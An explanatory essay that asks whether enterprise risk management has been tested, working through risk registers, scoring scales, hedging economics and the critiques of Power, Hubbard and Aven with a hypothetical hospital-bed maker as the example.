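# Whether enterprise risk management rests on tested foundations

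## What enterprise risk management is and what it would mean to test it

Enterprise risk management is the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks together, under the oversight of its board, instead of department by department. In a typical large company or public body, staff list the things that could go wrong, give each one a score for likelihood and another for severity, and report the highest-scoring ones to the board. The usual reference documents are the COSO framework, which a committee of US accounting and audit bodies issued in 2004 and revised in 2017, and ISO 31000, the international standard for managing risk, which was published in 2009 and revised in 2018.

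It is hard to say whether anyone has tested enterprise risk management, because "tested" can mean several things. Considering a particular risk makes these meanings easier to tell apart.

### One risk, from the register to the board

A hypothetical company makes hospital beds and buys the electric motors for them from a single supplier. Once a year, its department heads meet to identify what might keep the company from achieving its objectives. The purchasing director names the possible loss of the motor supplier through bankruptcy or a factory fire. Her entry goes into the risk register, which lists each risk with its likelihood, impact, owner and planned response.

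The purchasing director rates likelihood first. Scales differ from firm to firm, and many run from 1 to 5. *Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012), a guide that COSO commissioned from the accounting firm Deloitte, gives an illustrative scale on which 5 means once in two years or more often, 4 means between once in two years and once in 25 years, and 1 means once in a century or less. Working from the supplier's accounts and her memory of one similar failure, the director estimates that a supplier like hers fails about once in ten years, so she enters a 4.

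The illustrative scale for impact covers financial losses, press coverage, trouble with the regulator, injuries and staff departures, and the assessor uses the highest rating among them. Curtis and Carey leave the dollar amounts blank for each firm to fill in, and the bed maker has set level 4 at losses of $20 million to $50 million. Without motors, production would stop for four months at a cost of $30 million. The press coverage would be local and would rate only a 2, so the financial loss determines the impact rating, which is also a 4.

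The two scores place the supplier in a red cell of the risk matrix, a grid that assigns a priority level, usually shown by colour, to each combination of likelihood and impact categories. Some organisations also multiply the two scores. *How to Communicate Risks Using a Heat Map* (a heat map is another name for the matrix) does this on a three-by-three grid, where the products range from 1 to 9. On the bed maker's larger grid, the supplier gets 16 out of 25.

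The purchasing director now has to respond to the risk. She is its "risk owner", the term that ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the current text of ISO 31000, uses for a person with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004) lists four kinds of response. She could avoid the risk by dropping the motorised beds, share it by buying insurance against lost production, accept it, or reduce it. She reduces it by signing a second supplier and keeping eight weeks of motors in the warehouse. The first supplier is as likely to fail as before, so likelihood stays at 4, but impact falls to 2 and the cell turns amber.

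Risk managers call a risk's score before the response "inherent" and its score after the response "residual". Curtis and Carey admit that the distinction is trickier than it looks. COSO defines inherent risk as the risk if management did nothing. Some firms take it to be the risk if their existing controls failed, and others the risk today with those controls working. A score of 16 may therefore not mean the same thing in two companies' risk registers.

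The last step is the report. In many firms a chief risk officer, the executive who coordinates the process, gathers the entries from every department and shows the board the ten or so highest risks on one coloured grid. In others, internal auditors or management accountants do this job. The board compares these risks with the firm's risk appetite, the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of its goals. The bed maker's board has decided that no single event should cost more than $25 million. The supplier risk exceeded that limit before the response and is now within it. Next year the company goes through the list again.

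Under the older arrangement, purchasing would have worried about the motors, the lawyers about penalties for late delivery to hospitals, and the treasurer about a bank loan that the company would breach if sales stopped. Each would have kept a separate list, and nobody would have seen that one fire sets off all three risks. Risks can also cancel out. *Enterprise Risk Management* (Bromiley, McShane and colleagues, 2015), a critical review of the research, gives the example of a corporation with one division that loses when the euro rises and another that loses when it falls. Changes in the euro may hardly affect the corporation as a whole, so paying to protect each division separately would waste money.

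This view of the whole portfolio is the main thing "enterprise" adds, and scores from 1 to 5 cannot provide it. One drawback of qualitative scoring, according to Curtis and Carey, is that nobody can add up the scores or use them to work out how risks interact. They advise screening risks by score first, then estimating the largest ones numerically where they can be quantified.

### Where the idea came from

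For most of their history, companies handled risks separately. The finance department managed currency and interest rate risks, the insurance department handled natural disasters and liability, and operations handled quality and safety, each with its own tools. *Is enterprise risk management real?* (Arena, Arnaboldi and Azzone, 2011) reports that risk management in the 1950s and 1960s dealt mainly with what a firm could insure. Calls to manage risks together began with Felix Kloman's 1976 article "The Risk Management Revolution". Gustav Hamilton, a Swedish risk manager, wanted companies to look at their risks collectively, and in 1980 Crockford complained of a field "fragmented among a number of sects". Mainstream finance theory long held that a company wastes money by reducing risks peculiar to itself, because shareholders who own shares in many companies have already spread those risks.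 Finance scholars later found reasons for the spending, chiefly that such risks impose costs on the firm itself.

In 1993 James Lam, at GE Capital, became the first person to hold the title of chief risk officer. Two years later the standards bodies of Australia and New Zealand issued AS/NZS 4360, an early attempt at general guidance, which they updated in 1999 and 2004. Beasley and Pagach (2026) recount in *Enterprise Risk Management* that in 2009 their joint committee chose to promote ISO 31000 instead of revising its own text again. The term "enterprise risk management" seems to go back to a 1996 article by Holton, a year after AS/NZS 4360 was first issued, and Bromiley and colleagues date the first academic papers that use the term to 2001. Regulators, stock exchanges and rating agencies have since pressed firms to adopt enterprise risk management.

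### What COSO and ISO 31000 contain

The 2004 framework describes a process in which the board, managers and staff identify events that may affect the organisation and keep risk within its appetite, so as to gain "reasonable assurance" that it will meet its objectives. COSO divides the process into eight components: internal environment, objective setting, event identification, risk assessment, risk response, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. It draws the framework as a cube, with these components on one face, four classes of objective (strategy, operations, reporting and compliance) on another, and the organisation's units on a third.

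COSO expects enterprise risk management to give reasonable assurance that a firm will achieve its reporting and compliance objectives, which are within its control. For strategic and operational objectives, which also depend on outside events, COSO expects reasonable assurance only that management and the board will learn in good time how much progress the firm is making.

COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) replaces the eight components with five and puts twenty short principles under them. For example, the organisation "identifies risk", "assesses the severity of risk" and "develops and evaluates a portfolio view of risk". The accounting firm PwC wrote both versions. The second gives much more space to the choice of strategy. COSO also used it to correct what it regarded as misreadings of the first, insisting that enterprise risk management is more than a list of risks and is not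 a checklist.

ISO 31000 is a sixteen-page document that defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes pleasant surprises as well as unpleasant ones. It has eight principles, advice on building risk management into an organisation's governance, and a process: set the context and criteria, identify risks, analyse them, evaluate them against the criteria, treat them, then monitor, record and report. Compared with the 2009 edition, the 2018 one has more on leadership by top management and on repeating the steps as knowledge changes. ISO does not allow organisations to use it for certification. ISO has a committee draft of a third edition, which will replace the 2018 text, and comments on the draft closed on 1 March 2026, according to the Serbian standards catalogue.

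Both texts give principles. ISO lets users analyze risk with qualitative techniques, quantitative ones or a mixture, and its vocabulary allows "likelihood" to be either a frequency or an opinion expressed in words. Beasley and Pagach describe the frameworks as a conceptual overview that prescribes no particular version of the practice. Beasley sat on COSO's board for more than seven years and contributed to both of its frameworks.

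Engineers and bank regulators use predictive models of failure, which state explicitly how causes combine to produce a loss. An analyst can derive a probability from such a model and check it. For the bed maker, the motor supplier's factory might have a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. If it stops, there might be a 30% chance that the stoppage outlasts the eight weeks of stock, and if it does, a 20% chance that the second supplier can't fill the gap. Multiplying the three gives a 0.6% chance a year that production halts. Any of these figures may be wrong, but an analyst could find the error by checking them against the records of other factories. COSO's principles and ISO 31000 don't produce such a number. A firm that follows them may build this kind of model, but it may also just score the risk as a 4.

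### Three meanings of "tested"

Organisations already run one kind of check on their risk management. Under COSO's 2004 framework, calling the practice "effective" is a judgment about whether its eight components are present and functioning. An auditor can confirm that the bed maker has a register, that each risk has an owner and that the board gets its report. COSO also requires that risk has been brought within the firm's appetite, but the usual evidence for that is the firm's own scoring. Under ISO 31000, the outcome of a risk evaluation should be recorded and then "validated at appropriate levels of the organization", which means that managers sign it off. Researchers use "validation" to mean checking an instrument or a model against what it is meant to measure or predict. An audit of the process can be thorough and still leave all of the following questions open.

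Whether the scores measure risk depends partly on their reliability, the degree to which different assessors, or the same assessor on two occasions, give the same risk the same score. If the purchasing director gives the supplier a 4 and the finance director, working alone, gives it a 2, the score depends on who assigns it. ISO expects a structured approach to contribute to "consistent and comparable results", and Curtis and Carey expect fuller descriptions on a scale to increase agreement among its users. Both are claims about reliability that anyone with a risk register and two assessors can test.

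The other part is validity, or whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure, so that a risk scored 16 really is larger than one scored 8. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but still gives the wrong weight. The likelihood scale in Curtis and Carey's guide has one column for yearly frequency and another for the chance that an event occurs during the life of a project. A supplier failure that happens once in ten years rates a 4 in the first column. Its chance of occurring during a five-year contract is about 41%, which rates a 3 in the second. The company's assessors could all agree on either rating. Curtis and Carey do tell their readers to state the period.

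**Do the forecasts come true?** Forecasts can be tested for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the events that a firm gives a 10% chance, about one in ten should occur. The motor supplier alone can't show whether the bed maker's forecasts are calibrated, because either outcome is consistent with a 10% chance. That takes a backtest, a comparison of many past forecasts with what then happened. The bed maker could go through its registers from the last ten years and count how many of the risks at each stated probability occurred.

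Such a test would be difficult for risks rated 4, because that rating covers everything from once in two years to once in 25, or from 50% a year down to 4%. If the register holds twenty risks at that level, the scale is compatible with ten of them happening in an average year and also with fewer than one, so few results could prove it wrong. Even exact percentages would be hard to test, because a forecast may prompt a response that prevents the event. A count that starts from the register will also miss every loss that nobody had listed, so testers also have to start from the losses and look for them in the old registers.

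**Does adopting the practice improve results?** The effect of a practice is the difference between what happens to a firm that adopts it and what would have happened to the same firm without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so researchers compare firms that adopted the practice with firms that did not. The two groups differed to begin with, so a difference in their results need not come from the practice. This is the selection problem, which economists call a problem of endogeneity. If profitable firms are the ones that can afford a chief risk officer, then firms with one will be more profitable even if the officer has no effect on profit. Bromiley and colleagues give a similar example and find that most of the studies they review ignored the problem.

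The bias can also make enterprise risk management look harmful in a naive comparison. One study in their review found that chief risk officers were more common in firms with heavier debts, more volatile earnings and poorer share performance. Beasley and Pagach agree that adoption is far from random, with larger, more complex and more closely regulated firms in the lead.

It is also unclear which companies count as having adopted enterprise risk management. Arena and colleagues interviewed 30 people at nine Italian companies that all claimed to practise it, and found that the companies used different tools under that name and for different purposes. It isn't obvious which results to look at, either. If the practice helps mainly in exceptional times, as Bromiley and colleagues suggest it may, the accounts of ordinary years will understate its value.

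An answer to any one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose the bed maker's scores are worthless and another group of managers would have given the supplier a 2 and a 1. The meeting may still have prompted the purchasing director to find a second source of motors, leaving the company better off. A firm with well-calibrated forecasts gains nothing from them if no one acts on them. If a study showed that companies that adopt enterprise risk management earn more, it would not follow that a 16 is a larger risk than an 8. Proof that risk matrices put risks in the wrong order would not show that companies would do better without the meetings where people fill them in.

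## The case that the practice is well enough founded

A person can believe that a score of 16 measures nothing and still defend enterprise risk management. Different defenders point to the economics of large losses, what boards need to oversee a company, the discussions that scoring prompts, or the variety of risks that firms face. Only the economic argument has much statistical evidence behind it.

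### Managing the total costs less than managing the parts

René Stulz, a finance professor at Ohio State University, has argued for decades against the view that a firm needn't reduce its own risks because its shareholders have already spread theirs. In *Risk, the Limits of Financial Risk Management, and Corporate Resilience*, Stulz (2024) points out that by the same logic no firm should install fire sprinklers. In his example, a fire has a 5% chance of happening and would cost $1 billion without sprinklers or $100 million with them. Sprinklers costing $5 million save an expected $45 million, so a firm without them is worth $40 million less. Its shareholders can't get that money back by owning other shares.

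The reasoning extends to financial losses whenever a loss does damage beyond the sum lost. Economists call this extra damage a deadweight cost. In *Enterprise Risk Management: Theory and Practice* (2006), Brian Nocco, then chief risk officer of Nationwide Insurance, and Stulz describe a firm that expects a cash flow of $200 million and instead loses $50 million. To cover the $250 million gap, the firm has to raise expensive new money or cancel profitable projects, so its owners lose more than $250 million. Stulz had already concluded in *Rethinking Risk Management* (1996) that firms should aim mainly to protect against rare and costly outcomes of this kind, rather than to smooth out ordinary ups and downs.

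The reason to do this across the whole firm is that some risks offset each other. Suppose the hospital-bed maker has an export division that earns euros. There is a 20% chance that the euro falls by 10%, costing the division $10 million, and an equal chance that it rises by 10%, earning the division an extra $10 million. The two cancel out on average, but after losing $10 million, the company couldn't pay for a new production line and would forgo another $5 million. The expected deadweight cost is 20% of $5 million, or $1 million. Stulz uses these figures for a firm with a single currency exposure.

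Suppose the company also has a domestic division that sells beds for dollars and buys parts in euros. The division gains $8 million when the euro falls and loses $8 million when the euro rises.

| Gain or loss, $ million | Euro falls 10% | Euro rises 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Export division | −10 | +10 |
| Domestic division | +8 | −8 |
| Whole company, neither division hedged | −2 | +2 |
| Whole company, only the export division hedged | +8 | −8 |

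The company as a whole can lose only $2 million, which leaves enough cash for the production line. If each division managed its own currency risk, both might hedge by signing contracts with a bank to fix their exchange rates. The company would then be paying for two hedges against a danger it hardly faces. Hedging only the export division would be worse. The company would give up the gains that had been covering the domestic division's losses, and a rise in the euro would now cost it $8 million. If a loss of that size also rules out the production line, the hedge has created an expected deadweight cost of $1 million.

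Hoyt and Liebenberg make the same point about duplicated spending in *Evidence of the Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (2015), where they found higher market values among US insurers that had adopted the practice. Nocco and Stulz would go further and charge every new project for what it adds to the firm's total risk. Suppose a firm chooses a small acceptable probability that its losses will exceed its capital, and needs $5 billion of capital to meet that target. A project that raises the requirement to $5.1 billion needs another $100 million of capital. If holding that extra capital costs $8 million a year, the firm should deduct $8 million from the project's annual profit before deciding whether to go ahead.

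Good evidence supports the premise that risk is costly. Stulz reviews studies of events that made hedging easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the firms' own quality, so the studies largely avoid the selection problem. Perez-Gonzalez and Yun found that energy companies exposed to the weather became more valuable and invested more once they could buy contracts that pay out according to the weather. Gilje and Taillard found that when oil and gas producers' usual hedging contracts became less effective, their shareholders lost money and the firms cut investment and sold assets.

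But these studies are about hedging, which is much narrower than enterprise risk management. Firms mostly hedge risks that are near-term and easy to measure. Gold miners in Tufano's data from the early 1990s had hedged on average a quarter of their output for the next two to three years, and the oil and gas producers that Jin and Jorion studied had hedged about 4% of their reserves. A firm can't buy a contract from a bank to hedge against a failed strategy. For risks like that, the case for managing total risk rests on theory, and applying the theory requires estimates of how risks move together. Nocco and Stulz call some of those estimates "more art than science" and warn that correlations tend to rise in a crisis, when a firm most needs its risks to offset each other.

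The theory also requires firms to measure risks in money. Scores from 1 to 5 wouldn't show that the bed maker's two currency exposures nearly cancel, so the finance argument supports a kind of enterprise risk management that many firms with risk registers don't practise.

The argument would be weaker if firms that manage their risks together paid as much for protection as similar firms that don't, and had to abandon as many good projects after a bad year. The absence of disasters would prove little. Nocco and Stulz point out that if a firm aims to default no more than once in a thousand years, no one can ever tell from its record whether the chief risk officer did a good job. They want the board to judge how well the firm understands and manages its risks.

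### Guidance for boards

Beasley and Pagach defend the frameworks on similar grounds. They see enterprise risk management as a part of corporate governance, meant to settle who is accountable for a risk, what the board hears about it and how much risk a manager may take. They write that risk appetite is there to constrain managers and keep the risks they take in line with strategy, and is "not intended to predict outcomes". Beasley is partly defending his own work, since he helped develop both of COSO's frameworks.

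Enterprise risk management can fairly be compared to an audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts. People judge an audit committee by asking whether its members are independent and see the right papers, and whether companies with a good committee publish more reliable accounts, rather than by backtesting it as they would a weather model.

Luttenton, Samp and Stone (2026) take the same approach in *From Guidance to Action*, the latest practical guidance commissioned by COSO. They treat the framework as help in designing a risk programme and judge the programme by whether it changes decisions. In their example, a bank is considering lending to riskier borrowers at higher rates. Its leaders first decide how much loss they will accept for the extra return. They also agree to make fewer loans and tighten the bank's criteria if early missed payments exceed the expected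 range. The bank can do this without a precise forecast of its losses, but it has to keep to the agreement.

An outsider with access to the records could check whether the firm kept to the agreement. If firms with explicit limits took the same risks as similar firms without them, or routinely ignored their own triggers, the governance defence would fail. Beasley and Pagach list whether actual risk-taking matches stated appetite among the questions for future research. Their evidence from published statements isn't encouraging. The Dutch corporate governance code has required companies to disclose their risk appetite since its 2022 revision. Pagach coded the disclosures and found that most were general phrases such as a "moderate" or "balanced" risk profile. Even the more detailed ones rarely explained how the board communicates its appetite to the people who run the business units. Beasley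 and Pagach believe that firms' internal practice is more advanced than what they publish, but public documents can't confirm that.

COSO's own survey supports the same conclusion. Luttenton and colleagues report that 98% of respondents want enterprise risk management to play a more strategic role, but only 7% of programmes are fully integrated into strategic decisions. Of the respondents, 54% said that people see their programme as a compliance or assurance function, and 28% said that people see it as a strategic partner. If programmes are judged by whether they change decisions, many fall short even in the opinion of these risk professionals, who might be expected to flatter them.

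Beasley and Pagach claim only mixed evidence that enterprise risk management affects company results. They conclude that a programme's quality matters more than its existence. That may well be true, but it can also excuse any failure, because anyone can call a programme immature after it has failed. To test the claim, researchers would have to rate quality before they knew the results.

The comparison with an audit committee is also a weaker defense than it seems, because it fits COSO's principles but not the scores. When the purchasing director gives her supplier a 4 for likelihood, she has made a forecast, even if a vague one, and it can be wrong.

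### The conversation and the owner

Some defenders would give up the scores. They would argue that the bed maker gained from holding the meeting and from making the purchasing director responsible for the risk, whatever score she gave it.

Luttenton and colleagues are scathing about "scoring theater" and want managers to spend the time on what could go wrong, what would make them change course and who will be watching for it. In one of their cases, a transport company's director of enterprise risk management asked the board's audit committee to assess the company's risks separately from management. The two groups saw the risks differently, and the director treated their disagreements as the most useful thing to discuss, though a researcher checking reliability would count them as a defect in the scores.

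Nocco and Stulz say that a risk is owned when it affects somebody's performance evaluation. A treasurer at head office can hedge the whole company's currency exposure, but not the risk of faulty procedures in a factory. The people who work closest to such risks usually know best how to reduce them, and they are more likely to do so if they are accountable for the results.

Practitioners add that criticisms of risk registers don't necessarily apply to the frameworks. According to GRC Report's *The Problem With Risk Registers in Modern ERM*, an opinion piece in the trade press, neither COSO nor ISO 31000 supports basing the practice on a standalone list of risks, though neither forbids such a list. Both define risk by its effect on objectives, so an entry that isn't tied to an objective doesn't count as a risk under either definition. GRC Report blames the popularity of these lists on consultants'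 templates, software and auditors' habits.

Other defenders, such as Nocco and Stulz, put more weight on the inventory of risks. They call it the first step and blame incomplete inventories for several corporate disasters. Their example is the old UBS, a Swiss bank, which tried to bring its equity derivatives desk into its system for measuring risk. The desk used different computers and was making a lot of money, so the bank let it stay outside the system. The desk later lost so much that the bank had to look for a merger.

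The scores can spoil the conversation, which is a problem for the conversation defence. Luttenton and colleagues describe executives who don't want to own a high score and who haggle over likelihood and impact until their risk moves out of the red corner of the chart, even though the risk itself hasn't changed. They think this happens where people don't feel safe speaking openly, and only 20% of their respondents reported high psychological safety in leadership discussions. Scores also affect which risks get discussed. If a board sees only the ten highest-scoring risks, it may never discuss a serious threat that an inaccurate score has put in eleventh place.

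A company could test the defence fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign departments to hold the usual meeting with scores, a meeting without scores, or no meeting, then count the actions each took on its risks over the following year. If the departments without a meeting did just as much as the others, the conversation would have added nothing. Luttenton and colleagues offer testimony instead. For instance, an energy company left a product line after its risk programme showed how heavily it depended on one market segment. The example shows that the programme can be part of a decision, but the company might have left anyway.

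### Different risks, different tools

Robert Kaplan of Harvard Business School and Anette Mikes of HEC Lausanne reject a single verdict on the practice. In a 2012 article in *Harvard Business Review*, they divided risks into three kinds. Preventable risks, such as an employee of the bed maker bribing a hospital buyer, arise inside the organisation and bring no benefit. Rules, training and internal audits suit these. Strategy risks, such as launching an untried type of bed, are taken on purpose to earn a return. Rules can't remove them without removing the return, so managers need open discussion of what could go wrong and money to deal with it. External risks, such as an earthquake, are outside the company's control, but it can use scenarios and stress tests to imagine them and prepare to limit the damage.

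Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand*, give an example of risk-management tools that didn't suit the work. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs NASA's unmanned missions, lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999. One disappeared because of a navigation error after engineers used feet and pounds instead of metric units. The other probably crashed because a software fault shut off its descent rocket too early. The laboratory's risk staff had concentrated on quality-control checklists and missed problems building up in separate departments.

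The laboratory then hired Gentry Lee, a veteran aerospace engineer. He had each project team list every risk at the start, make a plan for each one and track how the plan developed. Lee thought his engineers, who had been at the top of their class and were used to being right, were too confident, so he made them talk about failure. Kaplan and Mikes conclude that quantitative models have their place, but that some organisations need long, searching discussions instead of objective measurement.

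The evidence here consists of case studies, and Kaplan and Mikes chose organisations whose risk systems had lasted at least five years and had top management's active support. This is a sensible way to learn how a respected system works, but it can't show that suitable tools were the reason these systems succeeded, because the sample excludes similar systems that failed or were abandoned. Kaplan and Mikes themselves wrote in 2016 that academic studies had "yet to confirm whether and how risk management practices add value", and they doubted the universal procedures that consultants sell.

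The view that the right tool depends on the kind of risk would lose its force if one standard procedure worked equally well for bribery, new products and earthquakes. It would also be weaker if people couldn't agree on which kind of risk they faced, and the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter shows how that might happen. A mix-up over units seems clearly preventable, but it occurred on a mission that NASA chose to fly knowing it might fail. Managers need to know beforehand which tool to use, so the view is useful to them only if they can tell which kind of risk they face.

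The argument also offers little support for the usual routine. The bed maker scores bribery, a failed product and an earthquake in the same way, but if Kaplan and Mikes are right, one procedure isn't the right way to manage all three.

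## The case that regulation and general practice built it

Critics of enterprise risk management say that firms put bribery, new products and earthquakes through one procedure because it came from auditors, regulators and consultants, who never had to show that it measured or reduced risk. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, has made the historical part of this case since the early 2000s. Douglas Hubbard, an American consultant who specialises in measurement, argues that organisations fail to test the method their other precautions depend on. Terje Aven, a professor of risk analysis at the University of Stavanger in Norway, objects to the concepts in ISO 31000 and to how ISO agrees on them.

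### How a record protects the person who keeps it

Power's chapter *Enterprise Risk Management and the Organization of Uncertainty in Financial Institutions*, written when COSO's first framework was still a draft, traces the practice to two sources, one of which was finance. In 1998 the US bank Chase Manhattan became concerned that its assets were growing too fast and that its traders were ignoring how much capital their new business required. It began to deduct a charge for capital from each unit's profit, much as Nocco and Stulz recommend. The bank set the charge using stress tests and value at risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed over a given period.

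The other source was internal control, the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate and its staff within their authority. COSO grew out of the Treadway Commission, whose 1987 report examined fraudulent financial reporting in the United States. Its sponsors are five bodies of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO first wrote guidance on internal control, then reused much of that text in its draft on enterprise risk management. The bed maker's routine, in which department heads fill in a register and an auditor can confirm that they did, comes more from internal control than from Chase's calculations. Power describes this approach as more about organisational design and process than measurement.

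Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to accountants, explains why the control version spread so widely. He separates primary risks from secondary ones. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. When people have more to lose from being blamed, they put more effort into managing the secondary risk. A written record helps with the secondary risk even if it does nothing about the primary one. If the bed maker runs out of motors, the purchasing director can produce her register entry, her score and the signed annual review to show that she followed the procedure. She therefore has a reason to keep them up to date whether or not the score was right.

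Power sees the same defensiveness outside business. He says references for university students have become so bland that employers hire consultants to make their own checks. He doesn't blame the individuals, who he thinks are acting rationally, and he considers each regulation reasonable on its own, but he worries about their accumulation. Magne (2011), reviewing Power's later book *Organized Uncertainty* (2007), reports that Power attributes the explosion of talk about risk to social demand and not to any increase in the risks themselves.

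The lecture's evidence is thin. Power looked through twenty years of accountancy magazines and noticed that risk management appeared regularly only from the mid-1990s, an observation he calls "impressionistic". He also accepts that the benefits people claim for risk management have considerable support. But he made a checkable prediction that public reports on risk and control would fall back on standard, defensive wording. The vague Dutch disclosures that Pagach coded some two decades later fit this prediction well.

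### The risk management of nothing

In *The risk management of nothing*, Power (2009) argues that enterprise risk management was part of the "intellectual failure" behind the financial crisis. *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a review on the blog Eight to Late, quotes the essay at length and explains its reasoning.

Power begins with the basic design, in which the board decides how much risk it will accept, managers build controls to keep the organisation within that limit, and somebody takes corrective action when a risk exceeds it. The arrangement works like a thermostat. Power blames this design for failures that people usually attribute to poor implementation or office politics.

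A thermostat needs a single setting, and Power doubts that an organisation has one for risk. The bed maker's sales director might accept heavy penalties for late delivery to win a chain of hospitals as a customer, and its internal auditor might not. Neither can learn from the board's $25 million limit how much danger to patients the company would accept in return for a cheaper bed. Power wants boards to treat risk appetite as the result of a continuing argument among people with different interests, in which values count as much as numbers.

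A defender could answer that the argument has to end at some point. Someone must decide whether to sign the hospital contract, and a written limit lets the board hold managers to what it agreed. Power's proposal doesn't exclude financial limits, but he objects to boards that write one down without having had the argument.

Power also argues that, because the framework comes from accounting, firms that implement it tend to multiply detailed controls, each with its own audit trail of documents. This takes a lot of work, but he calls the result a "cognitively comfortable world", in which staff focus on routine internal systems and feel they have done what the rules expect. Imagining how the company might fail is much less comfortable. It also gives auditors less to inspect, so people tend to neglect it when they are short of time.

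Power's last criticism is that enterprise risk management stays within the boundaries of the firm when it ought to challenge them, and so misses connections between organisations. The frameworks tell firms to "embed" risk management, for instance by writing it into job descriptions, but each firm does this separately. The bed maker now has two motor suppliers, and both might buy their magnets from the same factory. All three companies could keep excellent registers without anyone noticing that a flood at the magnet factory would stop both supplies of motors. Power concludes that the security enterprise risk management provides is limited to certain states of the world at best, and illusory at worst.

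As an alternative, he points to business continuity management, the planning that keeps an organisation running after a disaster, because it brings together specialists from different fields. He claims only that it may provide clues, and firms that practise it might also overlook the magnet factory.

The essay offers a diagnosis but doesn't compare banks that followed the frameworks closely with banks that didn't. Individual cases can't settle the matter. Bromiley and colleagues recall that the Institute of Internal Auditors praised Countrywide, a US mortgage lender, as an exemplar of enterprise risk management in 2007, and that it faced bankruptcy in 2008. Power could blame the design, while a defender could blame managers for ignoring a programme that looked good on paper.

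Power had already attacked the design in *The End of Enterprise Risk Management* (2007), which he wrote with David Martin, the chief risk officer of the investment firm AllianceBernstein. According to *Enterprise risk management 'doesn't work'*, a news report on the paper, they argued that the practice doesn't work at financial institutions and may even create additional operational risk (the risk of loss from faulty processes, people or systems). They said that the model itself was wrong, not just the way firms had implemented it. Their target was the ideal of a risk officer who controls every risk from one "mission-control" dashboard. They defined enterprise risk management as a purely quantitative approach, which would hardly include the bed maker's scores from 1 to 5. Their criticism therefore applies much more to Chase Manhattan's kind of risk management than to the ordinary risk register.

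### One method behind every decision

Hubbard thinks that most organisations use too few numbers and never check the ones they have, whereas Martin and Power think that financial firms expect too much from numbers. In *The Failure of Risk Management* (2009, with a second edition in 2020), Hubbard asks managers how they know that their method works. A manager might answer that it follows an international standard, that the auditors approved it or that colleagues find it helpful, but none of these is a test of the method against past outcomes.

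Hubbard explains why this matters with the engineering concept of a common mode failure, in which a single fault disables several safeguards at once. His example is United Airlines Flight 232, which crashed in Iowa in 1989. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems so that the pilots could keep control if one failed. When the tail engine broke apart, the debris disabled all three.

Hubbard compares an organisation's method of assessing risk to the tail of that aircraft, where all the safeguards meet. Suppose the bed maker protects itself with a second supplier, a stock of motors and an insurance policy, and each has a one in ten chance of proving inadequate. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them prove inadequate is one in a thousand. But suppose the company sized all three using a single score, and one score in ten is so far wrong that every precaution based on it is too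 small. The chance that all three are inadequate is then at least one in ten, a hundred times higher. Because a bad method can spoil the decisions about every risk on the register, and not just one, Hubbard regards an ineffective method as the biggest risk that an organisation has.

Hubbard also rejects users' satisfaction as evidence. In psychological experiments, extra information or training has sometimes made people more confident in their judgments without making the judgments more accurate. He compares the effect to a placebo. If he is right, managers could sincerely praise a scoring system that makes their decisions worse.

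The argument is a good reason to test the method, but it doesn't show that the method fails. It also depends on companies using the scores to make decisions, which COSO's own survey gives reason to doubt. If a company doesn't use its scores, wrong ones do little damage, but that is a weak defence of the method because correct ones would do little good. Hubbard sells training and quantitative analysis, so he has a commercial interest in concluding that scores aren't good enough, just as the consultants he criticises have an interest in the scores.

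### A definition reached by consensus

Aven, in *The flaws of the ISO 31000 conceptualisation of risk* (2017), finds ISO's definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" unclear and inconsistent with research on risk. One problem is that it ties risk to objectives. A family living below an unstable slope faces a risk even if nobody has stated an objective for them. In a company, shareholders, staff and customers have different objectives, and ISO doesn't specify whose count. Aven prefers to define risk by the consequences of an activity and the uncertainty about them, which requires no stated objective.

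His approach also separates a probability from the knowledge behind it. After studying the records of several hundred similar firms, the purchasing director might put a supplier's annual chance of failing at 10%. She might also put the chance of a new import ban at 10% because it seemed about right. One conversation with a trade lawyer could completely change the second figure. Aven wants assessors to report how strong their knowledge is alongside the probability, but a cell on a risk matrix has no place to record that.

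In *The strong power of standards in the safety and risk fields* (2019), Aven and Marja Ylönen fear that the authority of ISO standards holds back better ideas from research. ISO works by consensus, which it defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. A committee can therefore agree on wording that every delegation finds acceptable, even if specialists consider it confused. Once ISO publishes the text, regulators and companies treat it as authoritative because it carries ISO's name.

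In ISO's defence, a common vocabulary is useful only if people accept it, and ISO can revise its texts. Aven's objections are also conceptual, and the bed maker's annual meeting can still be useful despite a muddled definition. But the muddle does harm testing, because assessors who mean different things by "risk" may disagree about a score even when they agree on the facts.

### What the rules required

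The historical claim is easier to check than the claims about design. *An analysis of the maturity and strategic impact of investments in ERM* (Beasley, Branson and Pagach, 2015) describes most of the outside pressures on US companies. The table adds the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate accounting law that Congress passed after Enron collapsed.

| Year | Source of pressure | What it demanded | Did it require enterprise risk management? | Grounds |
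|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404 | Managers assess their controls over financial reporting, and auditors give an opinion | No | Enron and other scandals |
| 2004 | New York Stock Exchange rules | The board's audit committee discusses policies on risk assessment and risk management | No, only the discussion | The same corporate failures |
| 2008 | Standard & Poor's credit ratings | Analysts consider how a company manages and oversees its risks | No, but a better rating was an incentive | A belief that managing risk well makes a company more competitive |
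| 2010 | Disclosure rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Listed companies describe the board's role in overseeing risk | No, only the description | Comments that risk oversight is a key skill of boards |
| 2012, with first reports in 2015 | Model law for US insurers | Insurers maintain a risk management framework and report on it every year | Yes, in substance | The financial crisis and consistency with international principles |

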